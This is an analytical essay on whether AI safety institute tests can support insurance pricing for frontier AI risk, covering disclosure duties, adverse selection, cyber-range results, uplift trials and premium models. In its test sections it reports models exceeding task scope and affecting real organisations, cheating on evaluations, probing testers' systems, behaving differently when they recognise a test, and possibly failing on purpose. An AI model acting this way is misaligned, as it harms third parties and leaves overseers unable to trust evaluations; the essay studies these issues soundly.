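Commercial insurance puts the burden of disclosure on the applicant. Under Britain's Insurance Act 2015, a business seeking cover must tell the insurer every material fact it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert the insurer that it should ask more. A fact is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision about whether to take the risk and on what terms. The business must make a reasonable search for these facts, and it is treated as knowing whatever its senior managers know. American rules vary by state and usually rely more on the applicant's answers to questions, but an insurer can often rescind a policy it issued in reliance on a material misstatement.

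Under British law, an insurer can refuse every claim and keep the premium if the business hid something deliberately or recklessly. If the omission was careless and the insurer would have charged more had it known, the insurer can reduce the claim in proportion. For example, if a developer pays $20 million for cover that would have cost $60 million after full disclosure, the insurer owes only a third of any claim, or $100 million on a $300 million loss.

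A developer that submits a model to UK AISI or CAISI under a voluntary agreement takes on no comparable duty of disclosure. It can hand over the model without mentioning an employee's warning or a break-in the month before. But a duty of disclosure covers only what the developer knows or could reasonably find out. Outside testers sometimes discover flaws that the developer missed, so an underwriter would want both disclosure and outside testing.

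The usual penalties for misleading an insurer would be hard to apply to a public backstop. If a developer lied and the state cut its payment by two-thirds, the victims would bear the cost. The state would do better to pay them in full and recover the money from the developer, as far as the developer's assets allowed. A direct indemnity might also not count as a contract of insurance, in which case its statute would need its own duty of disclosure.

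Several kinds of material fact lie outside the model. The proposals in OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* (June 2026) cover many of them. Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what each proposal would need in order to work.

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, can strip out its safeguards. The insurer can then learn very little from a good test result for the protected version. OpenAI's blueprint would require developers to protect unreleased weights against hackers and disloyal staff. An underwriter would want proof of that security, such as the results of attempted break-ins.

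Incidents are harder to define. Khan points out that in 2022 Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, and that four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. An insurer could avoid some of this delay by writing its own definition into the contract and changing it at renewal. It could also ask about near misses, including any test in which a model reached the internet without permission. The developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, often could not answer, because it cannot observe what users do with their copies.

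OpenAI proposes a yearly independent audit of whether each large developer follows its own safety framework. Khan objects that this would not show whether the developer's public reports were complete, or whether it had redacted more than necessary. She suggests that a regulator hold confidential, unredacted copies of the reports. An underwriter would need the same copies, since the passages a company removes for security reasons are likely to describe some of its most serious weaknesses.

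The underwriter would also need to know the developer's plans. A model that answers questions for 1,000 customers could, six months later, be an agent with passwords and spending powers at 100,000 companies. eWeek notes that any compulsory testing rule would have to specify whether it applied to the model alone or to the model with its tools, credentials and network access. The price of cover depends heavily on that distinction. It also depends on how the developer plans to use the model internally, and an assessor working inside the company might be the first to hear of a change in those plans.

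### Three developers and one price

Developers might disclose much of this voluntarily if doing so lowered their premiums. Suppose three of them, A, B and C, have expected yearly losses of $10 million, $20 million and $60 million. Each knows its own figure, but the insurer knows only the average, $30 million, and charges all of them that amount. Each is willing to pay up to $15 million more than its expected loss to avoid the uncertainty.

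A will therefore pay no more than $25 million, so it leaves. The remaining two have an average expected loss of $40 million. If the insurer kept the premium at $30 million, it would collect $60 million from them and expect to pay out $80 million. When it raises the premium to $40 million, B also leaves, because its limit is $35 million, and the insurer is left with C, the most dangerous of the three.

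Suppose a trusted assessor can measure each developer's expected loss, and the insurer charges anyone who takes the test that amount. A takes it first, because its premium falls from $30 million to $10 million. The price for untested developers then rises to $40 million, so B has a reason to take the test too. When only C is left, the insurer can work out C's risk without testing it.

| Developers sharing one price | Premium | Without testing | With verified testing |
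|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | $30 million | A leaves | A takes the test and pays $10 million |
| B and C | $40 million | B leaves | B takes the test and pays $20 million |
| C | $60 million | C stays | C pays $60 million, tested or not |

Economists call this process unravelling. It works even if testing is fairly expensive. If A and B each paid $8 million for their assessments, about one developer's share of a $45 million assessor split six ways, their total bills would be $18 million and $28 million, still within their limits. But the developers must know their own risk reasonably well, and the test must measure it accurately.

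It also requires a price that testing can lower. If the state provides free cover, A gains nothing by proving that it is safe. That is roughly the position now, if Trout is right that governments already give developers an implicit guarantee. Compulsory cover at a flat price has the same weakness. A can no longer leave, which solves the insurer's immediate problem, but it overpays by $20 million a year and testing would not reduce its bill. C pays half of what it should. Compulsory cover priced by risk would restore the incentive to be tested.

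Unravelling also fails when developers can choose which results to reveal. Suppose a test wrongly rates C as safe one time in four. If C can take it four times and submit only the best result, and the errors are independent, C has a 68% chance of getting at least one safe rating (1 − 0.75⁴). The insurer can prevent this by having the assessor register every test before it starts and report every result.

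Current practice in Britain is far from that. In reply to a January 2026 parliamentary question about whether UK AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, Narayan said the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). There may be good security reasons for this, but it means an outsider cannot tell a developer that refused a test from one that took it and did badly. In the example, the insurer could identify C only because C's silence was conspicuous.

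Some developers may not want insurance at any fair price. A very large company can pay for most accidents itself. A smaller one may ignore losses greater than its assets, because bankruptcy limits what it can lose. If a company with $20 billion in assets causes a $40 billion disaster, the second $20 billion falls on the victims or the public, so the company has little reason to insure against that part. Voluntary purchase is therefore least reliable for the extreme losses that a backstop is meant to cover.

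### Making access a condition of cover

Without any new law, a private insurer can write a right of inspection into the policy, require the developer to submit each major model, and withdraw cover from any model the developer holds back. A state backstop could set the same terms for whoever chose to join. This would probably be enough for A and B, since they want cover and gain from testing. But a developer whose premium depends on the results may become less candid with the testers.

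The condition would not bind a developer willing to go without insurance. To reach that developer, Congress would have to make cover compulsory above some threshold of capability or computing power. A developer that refused access could then no longer operate lawfully, which amounts to a licensing regime. The June order does not prevent Congress from creating one, since its disclaimer only limits how officials may read the order. But the order is no substitute for such a law. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) credits the order with building the scaffolding for regulation but criticises it for leaving participation optional.

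OpenAI's blueprint goes further than the order, but not as far as an insurer would need. It proposes that CAISI evaluate the most capable models before release, once it has the staff and expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. For catastrophic risks, Khan thinks the plan's weakest point is its reliance on disclosure and later liability, since neither would stop a dangerous release or undo the harm. She also objects that the deadline rule would weaken the requirement most when CAISI was busiest, and suggests either funding CAISI to keep pace or giving it a short extension. Anthropic's rival proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests.

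Insurance allows a compromise between the two. The developer could release its model on time but pay the highest premium until the assessor finished, then get a refund if the result was good. In the earlier example, A would pay C's rate of $60 million a year and get back the difference between that and its own rate of $10 million. A three-month delay would tie up $12.5 million of A's money, which A could probably tolerate, and C would gain nothing by stalling.

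An American law along these lines would have to require more than a test before release. The right of access should begin when a company starts using a model internally, and should cover security records, incident logs and deployment plans. Developers should have a continuing duty to report material changes and a right to challenge a refusal of cover in court. The law would have to let CAISI share its findings with the insurers who set prices, despite its current nondisclosure terms. It would also have to give CAISI more money, because the centre is too small to use these rights without it.

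Britain has a further difficulty because most leading developers are American. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's approach, including no statutory powers for model access, weak controls on internal deployment and no mandatory incident reporting. But on 7 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a British AI law on the grounds that it could cut the country off from the newest models, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*.

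The refusals in September make his concern reasonable. A condition of cover would be less provocative than a general law, since a developer that declined would lose only its British public insurance and could still sell its models in Britain. For the same reason, it would put little pressure on an American company unless British cover was worth a great deal to it. Even a willing developer might be unable to comply if the White House blocked British testing again. Before relying on UK AISI to assess these companies, Britain would need Washington's written agreement, lasting at least as long as the policies, that they may submit their models.

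## What do the institutes' tests measure, and how reliable are they?

Even guaranteed access would help an underwriter little if test results were unrelated to future losses. UK AISI's tests cover hacking, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence, according to the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). Results can take several forms, and a high score on one kind of test may be a poor guide to performance on another.

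### Four kinds of test

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when it attempts a task. To test hacking ability, testers build a simulated company network, called a cyber range, give the model a goal and count how often it succeeds. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, one version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview got through all 32 steps of an attack on a UK AISI range six times out of ten.

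A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past a model's protections, sometimes by how long it takes. The time UK AISI's testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. By December 2025 they had still found a way past the safeguards of every system they had tested. An insurer worried about misuse by customers needs both capability and safeguard results, because a dangerous ability behind strong safeguards may cause few losses. If the model is stolen, only the capability results still apply.

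Uplift studies measure how much AI helps people complete tasks. Researchers give one group access to AI and another group only the ordinary internet, set both groups the same tasks and compare their success rates.

The fourth kind of test examines what a model does when nobody has asked it to cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a case that UK AISI found while testing hacking ability. In 9 of 43 runs, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The testers had turned off its hacking safeguards and deliberately given it internet access, which was their standard practice then but no longer is.

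With only 43 runs, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 35%. The nine runs appear to be among the ten that UK AISI counted in August across 122 runs of OpenAI and Anthropic models, which would leave one in the other 79. A gap that wide is unlikely to be chance, even with so few runs. If the models faced comparable tasks, an insurer could reasonably treat Mythos 5 as the worse risk for this kind of accident. The insurer still couldn't estimate how many accidents to expect in a year of ordinary use, when most customers are not asking the model to hack anything.

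### The December 2026 network test

On 1 December 2026 UK AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps to imitate the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path built in for models to find, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says this one had no planted way in.

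The testers gave three OpenAI models the goal of taking control of the research part of the network, and no human help. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, and Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, give the results:

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
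| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that it had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer".

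An underwriter could safely conclude that both models can break into a fairly well-protected network on their own. Two uncertainties remain, but neither weakens that conclusion much. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve attempts, but it may not always succeed, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still get twelve out of twelve about one time in twenty. The count for GPT-6 Astra leaves out runs that did not finish, and an insurer would want to know how many there were and why they stopped.

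At $168 each, successful attacks on 10,000 similar networks would take about $1.7 million in model use. It now looks unsafe for an underwriter to assume that attackers will save their best work for a few valuable targets because skilled people are scarce and expensive. This matters a great deal to a backstop, which would pay only if many companies had losses at once or one had an enormous loss.

UK AISI lists many ways in which the test differed from real conditions. Some would make a real attack more likely to succeed and others less likely, so the 100% should not be read as a real attack's chance of success.

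| Condition in the test | How a real attack might differ | Likely error if an insurer used the test's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The testers switched off the models' hacking safeguards | Ordinary customers would have to get past them | Too high for misuse by customers |
| Automated protection was running, but no person or AI responded to an intrusion | A security team could notice and stop an intruder during a 15-hour attack | Too high |
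| A setup error gave the models more access at the start than the institute intended | An intruder would have to gain that access first | Too high |
| The network was small, with no cloud identity services, real users or old systems | Most organisations rely on cloud services, and many have old systems | Unclear |
| The software updates dated from before September 2026 | Some companies would be more up to date, others less | Unclear |
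| The models worked without human guidance | Attackers could guide them, spend more or give them better tools | Too low |

No one can calculate a corrected success rate from these factors, because UK AISI did not measure how much each one mattered. It could measure some of them by running the same models again with the setup error fixed, and then with a team of defenders on duty. An insurer would learn far more from those runs than from another dozen under the original conditions.

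The result is better suited to a yes-or-no decision. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. UK AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet this threshold. The evidence bears mainly on the second half of the definition, since Zero Energy is one simulated company, not many real critical systems. A backstop could use such a threshold for admission, for example by covering a model rated Critical only if its developer had proved that the weights were hard to steal. Applying that rule requires knowing that the ability exists, and the test is good evidence that it does.

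### How often people attack

A range also can't measure how many people will attempt attacks. An underwriter needs reports of real attacks for that, and these changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that in September software makers were issuing security updates at record rates, but no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. By 24 November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI.

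The details of the attacks don't match the institute's tests very well. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed them largely to freely available hacking software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or with access from illegal resellers. The attackers worked faster and at lower cost against organisations that had neglected basic security, but they exploited no new weaknesses. The early losses seem to have come from ordinary attacks using cheaper models, whereas an insurer that looked only at Zero Energy might have expected losses from sophisticated new attacks using the best ones. Some of the early losses would not fall on a frontier developer's policy, because the attacker used someone else's model.

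Zero Energy could still be an early warning. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC takes it seriously enough to say that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". That is sensible advice for a company deciding how much to spend on security, but an underwriter would still need a numerical estimate of the risk.

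### When high scores do not become real-world help

In biology, an AI model's test score can be far from its real effect. AI models outperform experts on several written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory planning. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined whether this ability helps beginners with laboratory work.

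Researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in summer 2025. They worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, with no instruction except in safety and using AI. The main measure was how many completed three core tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus.

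Four people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference is far too small to show that either group did better. Models that scored very well on written tests had not measurably improved beginners' ability to complete the full task.

AI may still have helped. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 smaller steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, and 69% of it succeeded at the easiest core task, compared with 55% of the other group. The researchers pooled the results and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Only nine people finished the core tasks, so the trial could not have reliably detected even a doubling of the success rate. A doubling matters to an insurer covering a very rare disaster. The insurer also has to consider people the trial left out, such as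 trained biologists, teams, and beginners with more than eight weeks to work.

The participants' difficulties partly explain the gap. Models often gave them wrong genetic sequences and materials for one of the tasks, and beginners would have struggled to notice the errors. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was less useful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

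A second study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), found a much larger effect on computer-based tasks. Access to AI raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. That is an increase by a factor of about three and a half, although the paper says "4.16 times more accurate" because it compares odds. On one set of long written questions, AI made no real difference. The two studies used different people and tasks, so the gap between them doesn't measure exactly how much of AI's help disappears in the laboratory. Still, an underwriter who had only the computer-based study would probably have overestimated the risk from beginners in mid-2025.

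The United States has no finished official guidance on running such studies. On 24 November 2026, CAISI asked for comments on a draft, *Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (SP 2400-801). "SI" stands for super intelligence, following the September order. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) gives 22 February 2027 as the deadline for comments. An insurer writing a policy in January 2027 therefore could not require a developer to follow an agreed American method.

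CAISI's earlier draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, indicates why uplift needs separate guidance. It advises evaluators to first write down what they are trying to measure, then covers choosing and running tests and analysing and reporting the results. But according to ExecutiveGov, the draft recommends automated benchmarks mainly for structured tasks with checkable answers that stay the same over time, and describes them as less effective when people take part, whereas uplift studies measure people's performance. In the meantime, an insurer could ask for several features of Hong and colleagues' trial, in which the researchers registered their main measure before they saw the results, assigned people at random, and used assessors who did not know which group had produced the work.

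### Tools, effort and cheating

A test result depends on the model, the software around it, its budget and the skill of the people who set it up. UK AISI acknowledges that better tools, more money or a human guide could have improved the results on Zero Energy, and it did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A success is therefore strong evidence that a model has an ability, while a failure is weaker evidence that it lacks one. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the range, but a determined criminal with a year to improve the setup might get better results from it than UK AISI did.

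The choice of test also changes how different two models appear. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time and GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tried the same two models on 226 hacking challenges that use real systems and vary in difficulty. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 and Sol solved 34, so Astra solved about two and a half times as many. An insurer setting a relativity could use either result, since both tests are competent, but would get a modest difference from one and an absolute difference from the other. Neither result is a ratio of expected losses, which is a separate problem for pricing.

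Models also sometimes cheat by getting the answer in a way the testers did not intend, which can make them look more capable than they are. UK AISI built a monitor to find such cases and treats the count as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some. In one hacking test, a setup mistake had made the task impossible. The model tried to reach the institute's own testing systems from an outside service and set off a security alert, but did no damage.

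That test and Zero Energy both had setup errors. Such errors are normal in research, and UK AISI deserves credit for publishing them. But if $50 million of premium depended on the result, the developer's lawyers would look for every error. An assessor would need a procedure for repeating disputed tests and enough staff to carry it out.

Reporting standards are also uneven across the field. NIST notes that some published benchmark results leave out error bars, and that many evaluations have no human score for comparison. In a separate report, AI 800-3, NIST argues that evaluators should state the statistical model they use to interpret their results. Actuaries would recognise this as ordinary good practice. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

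### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it may be under test. It matters most for tests of conduct, because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. UK AISI found in its testing that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

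Suppose a model recognises nine tests out of ten and follows the rules in those, but breaks them in 10% of the situations it takes to be real. Testers would see it misbehave in 1% of their runs, and an insurer that trusted this figure would underestimate the problem tenfold. If the model behaved the same whether or not it suspected a test, its ability to recognise tests would not distort the result. The insurer therefore needs to know both how often the model recognises a test and how much its behaviour changes when it does.

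Little is known publicly about how much Mythos 5.2's behaviour changes when it thinks it is being tested. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) examines the safety document for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test and that this was influencing its actions. It found strong signs in 43% of its behaviour audits, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection is right where insurance is concerned, because nobody can correct the results for awareness without knowing the size and direction of its effect.

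Awareness of being tested is less of a problem for Zero Energy. A model can't pretend to break into a network, so its success counts whatever it believed about the situation. But a capable model could fail on purpose, which is another reason to trust a high capability score more than a low one. This is awkward for an insurer because the tests are better for identifying dangerous models than for certifying safe ones, and a developer seeking a discount needs its model certified as safe.

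### How quickly results age

An insurer selling a one-year policy on 1 January 2026 could have known that no model had completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Claude Mythos Preview became the first to do so in April, so the evidence behind the policy would have been out of date within four months. The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy between 10 and 13 November, and on 1 December it announced that two models had solved it. This was the most alarming result, and it would have arrived with a month of cover left.

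A model's capabilities can change without its name changing. One version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and an updated version completed it in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so the improvement may be partly luck. But the updated version also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts. A policy that covered "Claude Mythos Preview" would have covered both versions. It would be safer for a policy to name the exact version tested and treat any later version as new until the assessor has examined it.

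The tests also become less useful as models improve. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its Zero Energy range, and a model completed it the first time the institute tested the new models on it. Two models now succeed every time, so the range can be used to rank them only by speed and cost. Irregular's challenges leave more room to measure improvement, since GPT-6 Astra failed well over half of them. A large set of tasks of graded difficulty would suit an insurer better than one very hard network, although working through a single network is more like a real attack.

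Uplift trials go out of date fastest because they depend on people. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, and by December the models they had tested were well over a year old. An insurer could not wait for a new trial after every model release. It might run one every year or two and use quicker computer-based tests in between, checking at each new trial whether the quick tests' results had changed in line with the trial's.

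### The case for the tests

Despite these weaknesses, a private insurer would struggle to produce tests as good, because the institutes can draw on their governments' security expertise. The NCSC, which is part of Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, reviewed Zero Energy's design, giving UK AISI advice from people who know how governments and criminals attack. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, but NIST assigns it to develop methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies. This expertise would be most valuable for biological weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is secret and an insurer could hardly run its own experiments.

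Public testers can also run the same test on rival companies' models. Developers choose their own internal tests, so an insurer can't easily compare their scores. UK AISI ran The Last Ones on both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's conclusion that the recent gains in hacking were not confined to one family of models. This is useful to a backstop because it suggests that the risk comes partly from the industry as a whole, not only from one careless company. CAISI can extend the comparison to companies that haven't signed an agreement with it, as it did in April 2026 with the open-weight Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Its results will be less useful to outside insurers while the administration keeps it from publishing them.

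UK AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the test can't yet be used to compare developers. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future. Until then, an insurer that raised OpenAI's price based on the December report would be penalising the only developer whose models had been tested.

The tests may be most useful when companies fix the faults they reveal. UK AISI works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, and the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak increased 40-fold. It is hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to the institute, because the companies also employ their own testers. But a repaired safeguard lowers the expected loss even if nobody can measure the reduction, so a backstop would benefit from this work before actuaries could use the scores. The assessor would have to retest after each repair,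 because an insurer that saw only the original report would charge the developer for a fault it had already fixed.

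## Can test results be turned into premiums?

The price of a layer of cover is the expected yearly loss to that layer (the pure premium) plus a risk load and expenses. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026), which simulates a market for AI insurance, builds its quotes from the same three components. An institute's tests mainly help estimate the pure premium, and they can supply only some of the numbers needed for that.

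### A hypothetical premium

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose people make 50 serious attempts a year to cause a disaster with one developer's models. The model's help would be decisive in one attempt in ten, and the safeguards fail to stop one attempt in 50. Of the attempts that get decisive help, one in 100 ends in a catastrophe large enough to reach the state's layer. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is therefore 50 × 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in 1,000. If a catastrophe would cost the state $20 billion on average, the pure premium is $20 million a year.

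| Number | Value in the example | Do the institutes measure it? |
|---|---|---|
| Serious misuse attempts a year | 50 | No; police, intelligence agencies and developers know more |
| Chance that the model's help is decisive | 0.1 | Partly, through capability tests and uplift studies |
| Chance that safeguards fail | 0.02 | Yes, though usually as the time needed to get past them |
| Chance that an attempt with decisive help ends in catastrophe | 0.01 | No |
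| Average loss to the state | $20 billion | No; insurers and catastrophe modellers are better placed |

A tenfold error in any row changes the price tenfold. The pure premium is $200 million if there are 500 attempts a year and $2 million if there are five. Smaller errors also compound. Suppose each of the five estimates has a 90% chance of being within a factor of three of the truth, and the errors are independent. The price then has a 90% chance of being within a factor of about twelve of the right figure, which could be anywhere from under $2 million to over $230 million.

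Together, expenses and the risk load can exceed the pure premium. If six developers split the cost of a $45 million assessor, each one's share adds $7.5 million in expenses. Catastrophe bonds, which pass disaster risk to investors, offer a rough guide to the risk load. According to AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026), those investors have usually wanted two to five times the expected loss on top of the expected loss itself. That would add $40 million to $100 million, for a total of up to $127.5 million. Safety tests can't determine whether a government should charge this load. A government can borrow cheaply and take decades to recover a loss, so it might decide to charge none, and the total would then be $27.5 million.

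### Why comparisons are easier than absolute prices

Suppose the developer improves its safeguards so that they fail half as often. The pure premium falls from $20 million to $10 million. If there were 500 attempts a year, it would fall from $200 million to $100 million. The premium halves whatever the other numbers are, so an insurer could grant a relativity of 0.5 without knowing how many attempts to expect.

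Tests may therefore be more useful for setting relativities, the adjustments for each customer's risk, than for setting base rates. The insurer in the simulation starts with the industry's recent average loss and adjusts it for the customer's AI vendor and dependence on AI. A state backstop would have no recent average to start from, but it could still make the adjustments.

Halving the safeguards' failure rate halves the expected loss only if the factors multiply, they are independent, and every developer faces the same threats. Any of these assumptions could be wrong. Multiplication fails if there is a second route to the disaster. If theft of the model's weights adds another $20 million of expected loss, better safeguards don't reduce that part, and halving their failure rate cuts the total by only a quarter, from $40 million to $30 million. Threats can also move, because an attacker who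 finds one company's model too well guarded can try another's. The safer company would then deserve a bigger discount than its test results alone would justify, and its weaker rival a bigger surcharge.

The independence assumption could cause the largest error. Suppose 45 of the 50 attempts come from amateurs and five from skilled attackers. Safeguards fail against 1% of the amateurs and 11% of the skilled attackers, which still averages 2%. An amateur who gets decisive help causes a catastrophe 0.1% of the time and a skilled attacker 9.1% of the time, which still averages 1%. But most of the people who get past the safeguards are now skilled attackers, who are much more likely to cause a catastrophe with decisive help. The yearly chance of a catastrophe rises to about one in 200, and the pure premium to $101 million, though every average in the table is unchanged.

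The relativity is wrong too. If the developer blocks every amateur but no skilled attackers, its measured failure rate falls by 45%, while the expected loss falls by less than 1%. An assessor would need separate results for each kind of attacker before it could recommend a discount.

Safeguard results also usually come as hours of testers' work, and someone has to convert those hours into risk. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show one way to do it. Three of the six authors worked at UK AISI. Their model of yearly harm is

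*R* = *a* × *D* × ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts a year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The chance of success for someone who spends time *t* is *p*(*t*), and *f*(*t*) describes how the attackers vary in the time they are willing to spend. Safeguards reduce harm by using up some of that time. An attacker who loses a week to them reaches the same point a week later, and some attackers will have given up by then.

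How much safeguards reduce the expected loss depends heavily on how long attackers keep trying. Suppose attackers give up at a steady rate, after 160 hours of work on average. Safeguards that delay them by seven hours would lower the expected loss by only about 4%. If the previous version delayed them by ten minutes, a tester would report that the safeguards had become about 40 times harder to beat, but the fair premium discount would still be about 4%. A delay of 160 hours would cut the expected loss by 63%. Amateurs probably need much longer than professional testers do, so the true discount could be well above 4%, but insurers can't calculate it from the testers' times alone.

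Clymer and colleagues call their model a toy model, with highly uncertain parameters and some false assumptions. Experts would have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. The model may be more useful for writing policy conditions than for pricing. In one simulation, the risk passed the developer's limit three months after the safeguards suddenly stopped working, so a rule requiring repairs within one month would have been fast enough. An insurer could put such a deadline in the policy, but the simulation used example figures, and a faster kind of attack would need a shorter deadline.

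### Where a base rate could come from

When there are no loss records, the usual substitute is structured estimates from experts. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes one procedure. Each expert first makes an estimate alone, with a range of uncertainty. The experts then discuss their answers and estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set. The experts do this for five levels of AI capability, each represented by a test task that a model can solve.

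Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried a short version with a small panel that included two UK AISI staff. They asked the panel how likely a criminal group was to succeed in creating malware with help from a model that could solve a given hacking puzzle. The baseline without AI was 25%. The experts estimated 30–35% with the models of the time and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Dividing by the baseline gives relativities of 1.2 to 1.4 and 1.6 to 2.6.

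The panel worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same puzzles. One group thought that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them greatly. The other thought that real malware work is messy, so such a model would add little. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not resolve the disagreement. Even if an institute measured a model's score perfectly, the underwriters would still disagree about the premium.

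The disagreement is worse for the numbers the institutes do not measure. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attackers, their attempts, the chance of success and the damage. Nine security experts gave estimates for one kind, ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance of success. This may be partly because a probability can't exceed one, while a quantity has no upper limit.

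The researchers also used language models as simulated experts. The models' probabilities were close to those of the human experts, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. When these differences were carried through the full calculation, the two panels' estimates of how much AI increased the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and that advice applies to a treasury too.

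Even a panel that agreed could price only the disasters its members had thought of. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined yet. A base rate leaves out the last group, so it will tend to be too low. The paper proposes that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and an independent team of insurance underwriters estimate their probabilities and losses. The teams would repeat this process while officials combine the results. If the $20 million in the example covered one route to disaster, and the scenario writers found four more with the same expected loss, the pure premium would be $100 million.

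Nuclear insurance is the best reason to think the task isn't hopeless. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) cites a 1981 study that inferred from nuclear insurers' premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The leading government study had estimated once in 20,000. A 1992 analysis of actual accidents found that the insurers' estimate was more accurate.

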